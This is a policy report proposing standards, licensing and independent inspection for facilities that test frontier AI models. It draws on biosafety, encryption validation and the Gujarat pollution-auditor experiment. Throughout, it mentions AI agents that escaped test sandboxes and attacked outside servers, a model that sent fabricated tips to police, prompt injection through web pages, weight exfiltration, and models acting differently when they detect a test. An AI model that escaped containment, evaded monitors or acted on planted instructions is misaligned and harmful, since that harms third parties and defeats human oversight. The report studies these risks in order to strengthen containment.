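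Facilities need logs as well as configuration records, because the same model in the same set-up may behave differently the next time. Participants in a NIST workshop in May raised this variability as an obstacle to investigating incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Logs should include actions that the controls blocked, since these may be the only sign of an attempted escape. They also need protection against later changes. The operator can take a digital fingerprint of each log when the run ends and deposit it with an outside party. If the log later produces a different fingerprint, it has changed since the run ended.

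Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened, so keeping logs for six months would have been too short. Two years would leave a reasonable margin. Some clients will object, because a log can reveal how an unreleased model thinks and what it can do. RUSI's framework recommends contract terms that require evaluators to destroy data to protect against theft. An evaluator can meet both aims by deleting the weights on schedule but keeping encrypted logs that can be opened only in an investigation, on a supervisor's order.

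### Telling clients and victims

SC Media's commentary argues that an evaluator should have to tell a client about a serious fault in any system the client's runs passed through, even if the fault came to light in someone else's test. Most contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own test. The commentary also argues that clients should be able to ask the evaluator to check their past runs against a faulty set-up and report which ones it affected. The answer should give the run numbers and dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity and the evidence still missing.

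This proposal would be more useful in a standard than in individual contracts, because a small client may lack the bargaining power to get it. It would also make operators keep good records from the start, which matters because reconstructing them after something goes wrong is slow and sometimes impossible. In a drill, an inspector could declare one version of the test environment faulty and give the operator a day to list every affected run. The drill should cover all the operator's clients.

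Victims need quicker notice, but no contract entitles them to it. TechRadar's opinion piece reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a model had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. The piece's criticism that the October practices overlook victims is only partly fair. According to National Law Review, the practices call for notice to everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and for operators to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff.

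A standard should add a deadline, such as 72 hours after the operator identifies the victim, and make the operator responsible for meeting it. The client should not be able to delay the notice to prepare its own announcement. Irregular argues that people should agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which can contain a client's secrets. That is a good reason to write the procedure early, but the first warning doesn't need a transcript. The operator only has to tell the victim what happened, when, and which accounts or machines to check. To prove compliance, the operator should keep a dated copy of each notice and a tested list of contacts for organisations that are hard to reach.

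The standard should also define a reportable escape more broadly than the October practices define a control incident. Their definition excludes actions that an adversary caused, for example by hiding instructions on a web page that the agent reads. That exclusion makes sense for research into why models misbehave, but the owner of a hacked server suffers the same harm whether or not an adversary manipulated the agent, and a facility that let the agent reach the server has the same fault to fix.

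### Realism against isolation

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a test, because real attackers use the internet. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) agrees, and describes the consequences of inaccurate tests. If a test misses a dangerous skill, the developer may release the model without enough protection, and the harm could be far worse than one escape. A test that exaggerates the danger can hold back a useful model and make people distrust later warnings. A company network with no route to the internet could also make a model suspect a test, and the International Network warns that models may behave differently when they see signs of one.

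Internet access can also spoil a test, because the model may search for the answers online. The International Network lists this among the common faults in evaluations and advises evaluators to turn off access where it isn't essential. An operator can make much of what an attacker needs available offline by keeping local copies of software packages, manuals and public lists of known flaws. The copies will be incomplete, but the evaluator can report the result as a lower limit on the model's skill, and the developer can set its safeguards on the assumption that an attacker with internet access would do better.

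Some tests need a live internet connection, such as one that measures whether an agent can research a target from scattered public information. A standard should keep the network closed by default and let operators apply for exceptions. The application would have to name the skill being tested and show why local copies are not good enough, ideally with results from a closed version of the test. "Attackers use the internet" would not be a sufficient reason, because it applies to every hacking test.

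An exception should allow only what the test needs. The October practices recommend a strict list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway for all traffic. If the agent only has to read, the gateway should block it from posting messages, opening accounts or publishing software. Those restrictions would have stopped the worst behaviour at AISI. They would not stop everything, because a request to read a page can carry an attack and the gateway itself can fail, as OpenAI's proxy did. A monitor should therefore check each request before it leaves, and a person with authority to stop the run should be watching.

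The prompt should tell the model truthfully that the internet is real and explain the limits. This may reduce realism, but a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. Anthropic's tests suggest that truthful prompts would help some models much more than others, so the gateway has to work even if the model ignores the prompt.

Each exception should name the model and expire after a short period, perhaps a month. A more capable model would need a new application, to keep operators from relying on an outdated judgement, as AISI did. Someone outside the test team should approve an ordinary exception. If the model's safeguards are also off, the supervisor should decide, because the developer's filters would no longer stop an attack that got past the gateway. If the network can reach a copy of the weights, the standard should allow no exception, because the worst outcome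 would be a model copying its own weights out of the facility.

These rules would prevent some useful tests. That loss is easier to accept for a routine comparison between models than for a test that would inform a decision about whether to release a model with unprecedented skills. Irregular promised a white paper on internet access and safe test design in August, but it does not appear to have published one by late November. The paper could help most by giving examples of tests that produced different results with and without internet access.

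### What existing documents supply

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, already contains several of the clauses above. Laboratories must use competent staff and suitable methods, and keep records good enough for someone to repeat the work. When a laboratory finds that it did some work incorrectly, it has to consider the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, tell its customers. SC Media's proposal for notice after a fault would therefore be familiar to an ordinary materials laboratory. But ISO/IEC 17025 is mainly about whether results are reliable. Its rules on premises are meant to keep conditions such as heat and dust from affecting the test, and an AI test facility also needs rules to keep the test from harming people outside.

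ISO/IEC 42006 applies to organisations that certify companies' systems for managing AI. It can help a supervisor decide what an auditor should know, but it doesn't describe a secure test environment. NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models, is closer to an evaluator's daily work, and the International Network lists it as one source of advice on setting up sandboxes. But its main purpose is sound measurement, and a test can measure a model's skill accurately even if the network it runs on isn't secure.

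The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, gives good guidance on tracking versions, keeping logs and doing small trial runs before a full test. A facility standard could adopt the record-keeping parts with little argument. However, the guidance does not cover agents in detail and excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, so the riskiest runs are largely outside its scope.

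RUSI's framework deals with security. Hurel and her co-authors drew on 39 experts to write it, with financial support from Google. It rates the danger of giving an evaluator different kinds of access to a model, from asking it questions to changing its weights. It rates changing the weights as the most dangerous overall, because someone could use that access to remove safeguards or hide a flaw. But all seven of its risk categories concern harm to the developer's model or secrets, such as theft and stolen passwords, and none covers an agent that leaves the facility and attacks a third party. Its table of controls assigns each task to the developer alone or to both parties jointly, never to the evaluator alone. A supervisor would have to add duties for the operator, who controls the network.

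The October practices fill much of that gap. They are voluntary, but National Law Review expects courts and insurers to use them as a benchmark. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, may revise its guide to managing logs, and plans a working group on monitoring and containing agents. A supervisor writing a standard now should therefore put technical details in an annex that it can revise quickly, and keep the basic duties in the standard itself.

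### Borrowing from biosafety

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes already use graded containment. The US government's biosafety manual sets out four levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and Level 4 is for those that can cause fatal, often untreatable disease and may spread through the air. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. Staff can handle routine patient samples that contain HIV at Level 2, but growing the virus in large or concentrated amounts calls for Level 3. An AI standard could likewise set lighter rules for asking a model questions than for giving the same model hacking tools.

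Biosafety also offers a precedent for checking a barrier before relying on it. At Level 3, air must flow into the laboratory so that microbes do not drift out. Staff can confirm the direction on a gauge at the entrance before they go in, and specialists test the whole system before the laboratory opens and every year after that. The isolation check before a run serves the same purpose as reading the gauge.

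The comparison is limited because an agent, unlike a virus, may search its containment for faults. An evaluator may also be the first outsider to handle a new model, and so lack the decades of experience that biologists have with many of the microbes they classify. The manual's rule for uncertain risks is to start with stricter containment and relax it as evidence accumulates. This rule would also suit new models well, although the delay would be a burden for developers in a hurry.

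### An illustrative three-tier scheme

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, which RUSI's framework also uses. At AL1, evaluators can question the model and see its answers, but they get little information about how it works. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and more information about its training and safeguards. AL3 gives full access to the internal workings, with comprehensive documentation. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the results.

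These levels describe how much an evaluator can learn about a model, so they are a poor guide to the danger for outsiders. Charnock and colleagues count questioning a model with its filters off as a form of AL1, the lowest level, so an unfiltered hacking agent could be at that level. An evaluator can also use some AL3 tools through a controlled connection while the weights stay with the developer. A scheme for facilities should set the tier by what the facility holds and use the access level to decide how closely to guard the developer's secrets.

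The table is an illustration of how such a scheme could work, and no authority has adopted it.

| Tier | What the facility holds | Likely access level | Duties | Internet access for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote access to a model on the developer's servers, without tools | AL1 or AL2; AL3 through a controlled connection | Secure credentials, basic staff checks, configuration records, logs, notice to clients | None |
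| 2 | A sandbox where a model uses tools, either with reduced safeguards or in an exercise that asks it to attack | AL1 is enough | Tier 1 duties, plus a written boundary, target checks, an isolation check before each run, live monitoring, automatic stops, notice to victims | Closed unless the operator has an exception |
| 3 | A copy of the weights on the premises | Often AL3 | Tier 1 duties, plus full staff screening, secure enclaves, a cap on outgoing data, proof of deletion; Tier 2 duties as well if the model has tools | No exception on a network that can reach the weights |

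Some facilities will be hard to assign to a tier. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ordinary programming tools and leaves all its safeguards on. If the public can already use that model with the same tools, Tier 1 is probably enough, because the test adds little danger. If the model is unreleased, Tier 2 should apply until someone knows what it can do. The tiers also don't cover other hazards on the premises, so a facility that keeps details of unpublished flaws in phones and routers should guard those details as carefully as model weights, whatever its tier.

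A developer's own facility would usually be in Tier 3, and would also have Tier 2 duties when it tests agents. This would put the strictest rules on the companies with the most money. A small evaluator that works remotely could stay in Tier 1, where costs would be low enough for new firms to enter. Evaluators might avoid the higher tiers by giving up their most realistic tests, so a supervisor should watch whether the number of Tier 2 facilities falls after the rules take effect.

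### The scheme at Irregular

In its scenario, Irregular asked a model to help a malicious employee steal data from a company. The test was an attack exercise with tools, so it would belong in Tier 2 whether or not the model's filters were on. If tests were classified by access level alone, it could have been an AL1 test with the lightest rules.

The clause requiring an isolation check before each run would have caught the error. The boundary would have described the network as closed, as Anthropic had told its models. The program in the sandbox would then have reached the outside server, and the run would not have started. Even if neither company suspected a misunderstanding, they would have discovered it on the first day of testing, before a model had sent any commands.

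Checking the company names would have achieved less, because the network would have stayed open. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though perhaps not once models become more capable. At OpenAI, the same check might have missed the flaw in the proxy, and the operator would then have depended on canaries, live monitoring and automatic stops.

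Configuration records would have helped with the clean-up at Irregular. Anthropic's first search of its logs missed the January break-in. If each record had shown the network access the run actually had, Irregular could have given every client a full list of affected runs as soon as it learned of the fault.

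## Admitting facilities and keeping inspectors independent

Irregular did not need anyone's permission to open its test network. A supervisor with a written standard could decide which facilities may test dangerous models, for how long and on what terms. The facilities would then need honest inspectors, but many people with the right skills work for the companies involved or hope to. Regulators of pathogens, encryption and factory pollution have dealt with similar problems for decades.

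### Registration, accreditation and licensing

When an operator registers a facility, it tells the supervisor where the facility is, who runs it and what kinds of test it does. The supervisor does not assess safety. Registration might take an operator a few days of paperwork. Registration alone would not have closed Irregular's open connection, but in July 2026, once Irregular had confirmed the connection, a supervisor with a register could have asked every other operator to look for the same fault that week.

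To accredit a facility, a recognised body examines its staff, equipment and methods and decides whether it is competent to do stated kinds of test. In the United States, NVLAP, a NIST programme, accredits laboratories. Its assessors visit before the first accreditation, in the first renewal year and then every two years. They can catch an incompetent operator, but a laboratory without accreditation can usually keep working for customers who don't insist on it. The same is true of AI auditors without California's new designation.

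Licensing allows the supervisor to keep an unfit operator from starting and to shut down one that breaks the licence conditions. It is also the most expensive option, because an operator cannot work while it waits for a decision and the government needs skilled staff to judge the application.

| Form of admission | What it can prevent | What it costs | Effect on a network left open by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
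| Registration | Warnings that never reach an affected facility | A few days of paperwork; clients may mistake it for approval | None, until someone reports the fault |
| Accreditation | Careless methods and poor records | Fees and months of preparation | Assessors might find it on a visit |
| Licence | Unfit operators starting work, or continuing after a serious breach | Delay, skilled officials and possibly fewer facilities | The supervisor can require a check before every run and punish its omission |

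A supervisor could combine registration, licensing and accreditation. Under a tiered standard, an evaluator that only questions a model remotely might just have to register, while one that runs hacking agents or stores model weights would need a licence. Accreditation could count as evidence in the licence application, so that officials could largely accept the facility's record-keeping without checking it again and spend their time checking how well it isolates models.

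### From registration to renewal

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, sketches an admission process for companies that develop high-risk models. A company registers its model and assesses itself, the regulator assigns a risk tier, and the company submits a security plan. Officials review the plan, inspect the company and decide whether to approve it, then continue with audits and reports. With some changes, the same sequence would work for a test facility.

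At registration, the operator should name the owner of the premises and equipment, the tests it wants to run, and a person the supervisor can reach at any hour. The supervisor then confirms the tier, so that the operator doesn't spend money on the wrong application.

The application should contain the network design, the monitoring plan, the staff list, a standard client contract, and the instructions for one realistic test with the hidden answers removed. Reviewers mainly check these documents for contradictions, such as the one between the prompt and the network at Irregular.

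Inspectors then test the site before any unreleased model arrives. They can run their own program in the sandbox to look for a route out, simulate an escape to see whether the monitors catch it, and ask a junior employee to stop a run. A new facility has no records to examine yet, so the operator can do a few trial runs with a model that is already public and use the logs to explain what happened.

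The official who decides on the licence should not be the person who ran the site test, because inspectors who have spent a week helping an operator fix its faults may want to see it pass. The supervisor can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and should give written reasons so that the operator can appeal.

A licence also needs a scope. It should name the premises, the kinds of test, whether the operator may hold model weights, and how capable a model the operator may test with the filters off. An operator that wants to go beyond that scope applies for an amendment. Without a scope, a company that had shown it could safely test last year's public models could bring in a far more capable one under the same licence.

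Licences should come up for renewal often, perhaps every year. A three-year licence granted in December 2023 would still be in force in early December 2026, even though the models of 2023 could not have carried out most of the July 2026 attacks.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program has run a licensing system of this kind since the early 2000s. It regulates universities, companies and government laboratories that possess, use or transfer any of a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins called "select agents". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which deals with human health, runs it with the Agriculture Department's inspection service for animals and plants. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, studied the program for lessons about AI.

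A laboratory must register for each agent it wants to work with. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people involved, and one of the two agencies inspects the premises before work starts. The laboratory also needs plans to prevent theft, protect staff from infection and respond to accidents. Inspectors return when the registration is due for renewal every three years, when the laboratory wants to add an agent, and after a serious breach. They also make spot checks, often unannounced.

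These rules apply from the start of research, because handling a pathogen is dangerous even if no one makes a product from it. The programme is therefore a closer precedent for AI test facilities than laws that take effect when a model goes on sale. Some experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs, need separate approval from senior officials. By late 2021 the programme had prevented about ten experiments in its potentially hazardous category.

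The programme had about 300 registered organisations in 2016 and roughly 230 by the early 2020s. In 2016, renewals alone would have required about 100 inspections a year. By then the programme had suspended or revoked the registration of about ten organisations for breaking the rules, and according to former inspectors, some laboratories never got through their first registration.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably made laboratories safer. Their evidence is suggestive but limited, consisting largely of those sanctions and interviews with three former CDC officials. The sanctions show that inspectors found violations, but nobody knows how many they missed. For about a decade, inspectors failed to notice that an Army laboratory in Utah that belonged to the programme was sending out anthrax samples that it believed were dead but that contained live spores.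 As with the AI escapes, an outsider noticed first, when a private laboratory that had received a sample discovered the problem in 2015.

The programme has also stopped important work. In July 2019 CDC suspended research on select agents at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because of how it decontaminated wastewater. The laboratory resumed some work in November and regained full permission in March 2020. A supervisor of AI facilities should expect pressure not to suspend an evaluator that several developers depend on.

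The programme does not delegate inspections to private firms. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that its federal inspectors usually have strong technical knowledge but need more continuous training to keep up with research. They think outside experts could advise the inspectors but doubt that private firms should replace them. The inspectors' knowledge is some evidence against the claim that only private inspectors can understand advanced technology, though Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that governments have found it harder to hire AI experts than biologists.

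Government inspectors have conflicts of interest too. CDC runs its own high-security laboratories, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2017 that the programme was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversees. The other agency that runs the programme takes the lead in inspecting CDC's laboratories. AISI would need a similar arrangement if the UK government asked it to supply inspectors, because it also runs a facility.

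The American programme's worst weakness is its fixed list, which covers pathogens already known to be dangerous but not ones that scientists might engineer. Canada also has a list, with strict rules for the pathogens on it, but it requires a licence for risky work with novel pathogens too. Applicants must assess the risks of their own research and plan how to control them. An AI licence that covered only named dangerous models would miss new ones within months. A better licence would keep a checklist for known faults, such as an open connection, and require a fresh risk assessment for any untested model.

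### Encryption products

Public officials and private laboratories share the work in the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST and a Canadian agency set up in 1995. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that scrambles data to keep it secret. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, so a manufacturer that wants to sell to them for this purpose has to go through the programme.

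The manufacturer chooses one of around 20 laboratories accredited by NVLAP and pays it to test the module against a federal standard. The laboratory sends its report to government reviewers, who question anything that looks wrong. They then issue a certificate, normally valid for five years. The laboratory may not test a module that it helped design or build, or that it has a financial interest in. The programme has issued about 5,000 certificates.

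NIST reported that, in the early years of outside testing, laboratories found security flaws in about half of the first 164 modules it surveyed. Manufacturers could then fix the flaws before validation. This is a good reason to think that AI facilities would also have faults their operators had not noticed.

In 2018 the cryptographers Shaanan Cohney, Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger studied the public certification documents for hundreds of products that used an old method of generating random numbers. In twelve of the documents, the manufacturer openly described a secret key fixed permanently in the software, which meant that anyone who extracted the key could predict the supposedly random numbers. Both the laboratories and the government reviewers had let the flaw through because the standard did not clearly rule it out. Private testers and public reviewers can easily miss the same flaw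 if both check only what the standard lists.

The programme is also slow. By 2024 many manufacturers were waiting more than a year for the government's review after their laboratory had finished its tests. NIST tried to shorten the queue by issuing interim certificates that last two years instead of five. More private laboratories would not have helped much, because government reviewers were in short supply. A supervisor of AI facilities could create the same queue by reading every private inspector's report in full.

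When a manufacturer fixes a validated module, the change can require more testing or paperwork, so a customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. A facility's licence should therefore let the operator fix a security flaw immediately and tell the supervisor afterwards.

### Seven security regimes compared

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry. They found that a successful system needs an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way of checking compliance, and penalties. When one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security. They also recommend matching the burden to each company's risk and size,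 and consulting the companies that have to comply.

This finding is a reason to recruit staff before creating a licence for test facilities. A supervisor with strong legal powers but no network engineers could issue licences that gave little assurance about the facilities holding them.

Mitch and colleagues compare three ways of enforcing security among AI developers, as well as voluntary cooperation. They expect compulsory government standards to achieve the most security at the highest cost. Approving developers for federal use would be cheaper but would cover only those that want to sell to the government. Certification by an industry body would draw on companies' expertise, but its rules might be lenient because companies could refuse to join. These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements. They also mostly concern theft, misuse and tampering, and a developer that guards its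 weights very well may still let an AI agent attack someone else.

The federal option would suit test facilities fairly badly. Some evaluators work for governments, but most clients are developers, who might not care about federal approval. The government could address this by accepting test results only from approved facilities, but that would not cover dangerous tests that a developer commissions for its own use.

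### Keeping enough facilities open

Outside evaluators often get less than two weeks' notice to test a model before release. If the only suitable facilities were waiting for licences, a developer could test the model on its own premises or release it with less outside testing, and either could be worse for the public than a test in an imperfect facility. A licensing law should therefore cover developers' own facilities from the same date as outside evaluators' facilities, because a law that covered only outside evaluators would push dangerous tests into places that nobody inspects.

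If 30 facilities apply when the law takes effect and the supervisor can process two applications a month, the last applicant will wait 15 months. The supervisor could start with the facilities that hold model weights or run agents without filters, and let the others keep operating under provisional licences if they pass a remote isolation check. Automatic approval after a deadline would be a mistake, because it would reward operators for submitting complicated applications to an understaffed office.

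High costs could also leave the field to a few rich firms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the field as already fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places, with auditors who lack shared standards, tools and legal protection. A small university group could not spend a year preparing an application before its first test. It might instead rent time in a licensed facility, as biologists share expensive laboratories. The facility's operator would remain responsible for isolation.

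### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A private inspector can save a supervisor time only if the inspector's reports are true. The best test of how to get true reports took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose its auditor, paid the fee and could hire someone else the next year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, four economists working with the state's pollution regulator, published the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

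The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, well above the usual price. Soon after the auditors' visits, independent technical teams visited a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements also earned more.

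Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many auditors had recorded readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

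Some audit firms worked in both groups during the experiment. They reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come simply from picking more honest auditors. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

### How far the result carries over

The old system in Gujarat resembles the market for AI testing, where the company being examined usually chooses its examiner. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer invited or hired the evaluator, and that the developer controls the terms either way. The Gujarat experiment gives a supervisor strong grounds for not letting a facility choose its own inspector.

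But random assignment would be harder with so few qualified inspectors. Gujarat had enough auditors to draw lots. If a supervisor had approved six inspection firms, and four of them competed with the facility or worked for its clients, only two would be left to choose from. Each new inspector would also learn some of the facility's secrets. The supervisor could keep a small panel of screened inspectors, exclude those with a conflict of interest and choose at random among the rest. If the panel was too small, public staff would have to do the inspection.

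The repeat measurements are easier to apply to AI facilities. A second inspector can run the isolation check again or plant a different imitation escape. The facility may have changed its network for good reasons between inspections, so the first inspector should save the settings they find. Judgements about staff competence or acceptable risk are harder to check this way, and two honest inspectors may disagree about them.

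Re-checking a random fifth of inspections would cost far less than reviewing every report in detail. An inspector who falsified five reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-checked. The chance is lower for an inspector who falsifies only one, so the supervisor should always re-check inspections of the most dangerous facilities.

The experiment tested several changes together, so it is hard to know how much each one contributed. A supervisor who copied random assignment but kept the old fees and dropped the re-checks could not expect the same results. Honest reports would also have helped less if factories had faced no penalties. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and a supervisor of AI facilities would need comparable powers for accurate inspections to change behaviour.

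### The evaluators' own rules

AI evaluators have written independence rules for themselves. Twelve research organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR calls an industry group. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, one of the four organisations that embed assessors in OpenAI.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter published on 18 September, with more than 100 signatories. It says AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest, and refuse any payment that depends on its findings. The letter also calls on companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. It calls on evaluators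 to be open about their methods, findings and terms of access.

These conditions would rule out some bad arrangements, but a company could still choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. The auditors in Gujarat could have met the same conditions on paper, since the factories did not own them and the official fee did not depend on the result. They still had a reason to please the factories, which decided whether to hire them again.

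The Forum's more detailed document, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, includes a checklist. Section 2.2 bars the company that provides the system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Among other things, the evaluator must disclose equity stakes, including those held by a competitor of the company, and whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

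Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, thinks these rules are far too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money and staff moving between AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. Wealthy investors in AI companies also give to the charities, which fund evaluators. The co-founder of Guidelight, a Forum member, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded those companies' inspectors.

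His evidence shows that these ties exist, but he identifies no finding that an evaluator softened because of them. He says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it, not the motives of individuals. He uses the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. By that test some of the ties matter a good deal, especially for a public authority that has to justify a stop order in court. The ties also extend to research on regulation. Open Philanthropy, one of the charities at the centre of effective altruism, helped fund RAND's study of security regimes, although RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings.

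People involved in the Forum responded to that post by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, he objects that AEF-1's questions cover simultaneous employment but not recently ended jobs, past consulting or job offers. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic.

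METR's published disclosures do mention those talks, and AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could cover them even though the checklist question does not. But disclosure only warns the reader, and for an inspection that could close a business, the evaluator in question should have stepped aside.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In April 2025, Anthropic was an investor in Goodfire, another of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify the firm. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so this is evidence of a gap in the rules rather than of a biased assessment. The gap would matter more in facility inspections, where a competitor could gain from a harsh report or from seeing another firm's test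 answers.

His other complaints concern family and friends, undisclosed investments by an evaluator's donors, and the hope of future access. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister before assessing it, and says no specific question on the checklist would catch this.

### Jobs before and after an inspection

A supervisor could adopt stricter employment rules from other fields. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant for 48 months. US conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal officials from working on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. An accounting firm may not audit a public company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

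Conflict-of-interest rules for facility inspectors have to leave some qualified people eligible. A single testing company can work for several leading developers, and Irregular has tested models from at least four. If the supervisor excluded anyone who had worked for any of a facility's clients in the past four years, it would lose a large share of the people who understand these systems. It seems more practical to bar people from inspecting a facility for two years after they work for its operator, the operator's owner or a direct competitor, and to ban inspectors from any discussion of a job with these companies during an inspection. Inspectors should also have to wait, perhaps for a year, before they take a job at a facility they have inspected.

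For people whose only link is to a client, the supervisor could adapt a rule that American heart associations use when writing medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how an agent got out of a sandbox, while someone else decided whether the operator had broken its licence. The supervisor should also apply the rules to close relatives' investments.

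### Paying for evaluators and inspectors

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure use. It therefore doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses, but it still needs them to invite it back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats.

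Control over publication can also limit an evaluator that takes no money. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions restricted how precisely METR could describe the acceleration of the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others go faster. That may well be a good reason, but in an inspection the supervisor should judge such reasons, and the company should only be able to argue its case.

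Several proposals would separate the evaluator from the company that pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading developers pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene its founding members and provide the first instalment. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by cancelling a contract. But the developers share an interest in light scrutiny, and if the industry body controlled the fund, an evaluator might still worry about offending all of them.

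In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh go further by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each audit. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so they want Congress to give agencies a role in overseeing private auditors rather than rely on government to do all the testing. Their plan combines neutral assignment with central payment, as the Gujarat experiment did. Its weakness is that companies would opt in to the fee, so a developer that disliked its auditors might be able to leave.

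The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector or evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | The government, from its own staff | Taxpayers | Government auditors, from time to time |
| Encryption modules | The manufacturer, from accredited laboratories | The manufacturer | Government reviewers, for every report |
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | Nobody, routinely |
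| Gujarat's experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Independent teams, for a random sample |
| METR's risk assessments | The developer and METR, by agreement | Donors; developers give free access | No outside body is required to |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse accredits the auditors |

A licence would let the supervisor make the fee compulsory. An earlier estimate was that inspecting 20 facilities twice a year would take roughly 12 to 30 full-time staff. If each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $3.6 million to $9 million, or $180,000 to $450,000 per facility. OpenAI or Google could easily afford this, but it could force a small non-profit to close.

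Developers should pay most of the supervisor's budget, in proportion to their revenue. Public companies in the United States fund the oversight of auditors through a similar levy, based largely on their market value. A charge for each inspection or dangerous run would be simpler to calculate, but it would give operators a reason to test less and avoid calling an inspector when they were unsure. The legislature should fix the levy for several years at a time so that developers cannot threaten the supervisor's budget during an investigation.

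## Inspecting a facility and acting on what is found

Even a well-paid, independent inspector has to find faults that the operator has missed. Irregular and Anthropic both honestly believed that Irregular's test network was closed, so an inspector who had only asked them would have got the wrong answer from both. Inspectors should therefore measure as much as they can themselves. When they find something serious, the supervisor may have only hours to decide how much of the facility to stop.

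### An inspection in order

The inspectors first confirm the set-up. They draw their own map of the network, trace the cables, look for wireless connections and compare the result with the design in the licence. They should ask the client for its prompts, because the operator's copy may be out of date. If the weights are on the premises, the inspectors can use a digital fingerprint to confirm which version of the model the operator holds.

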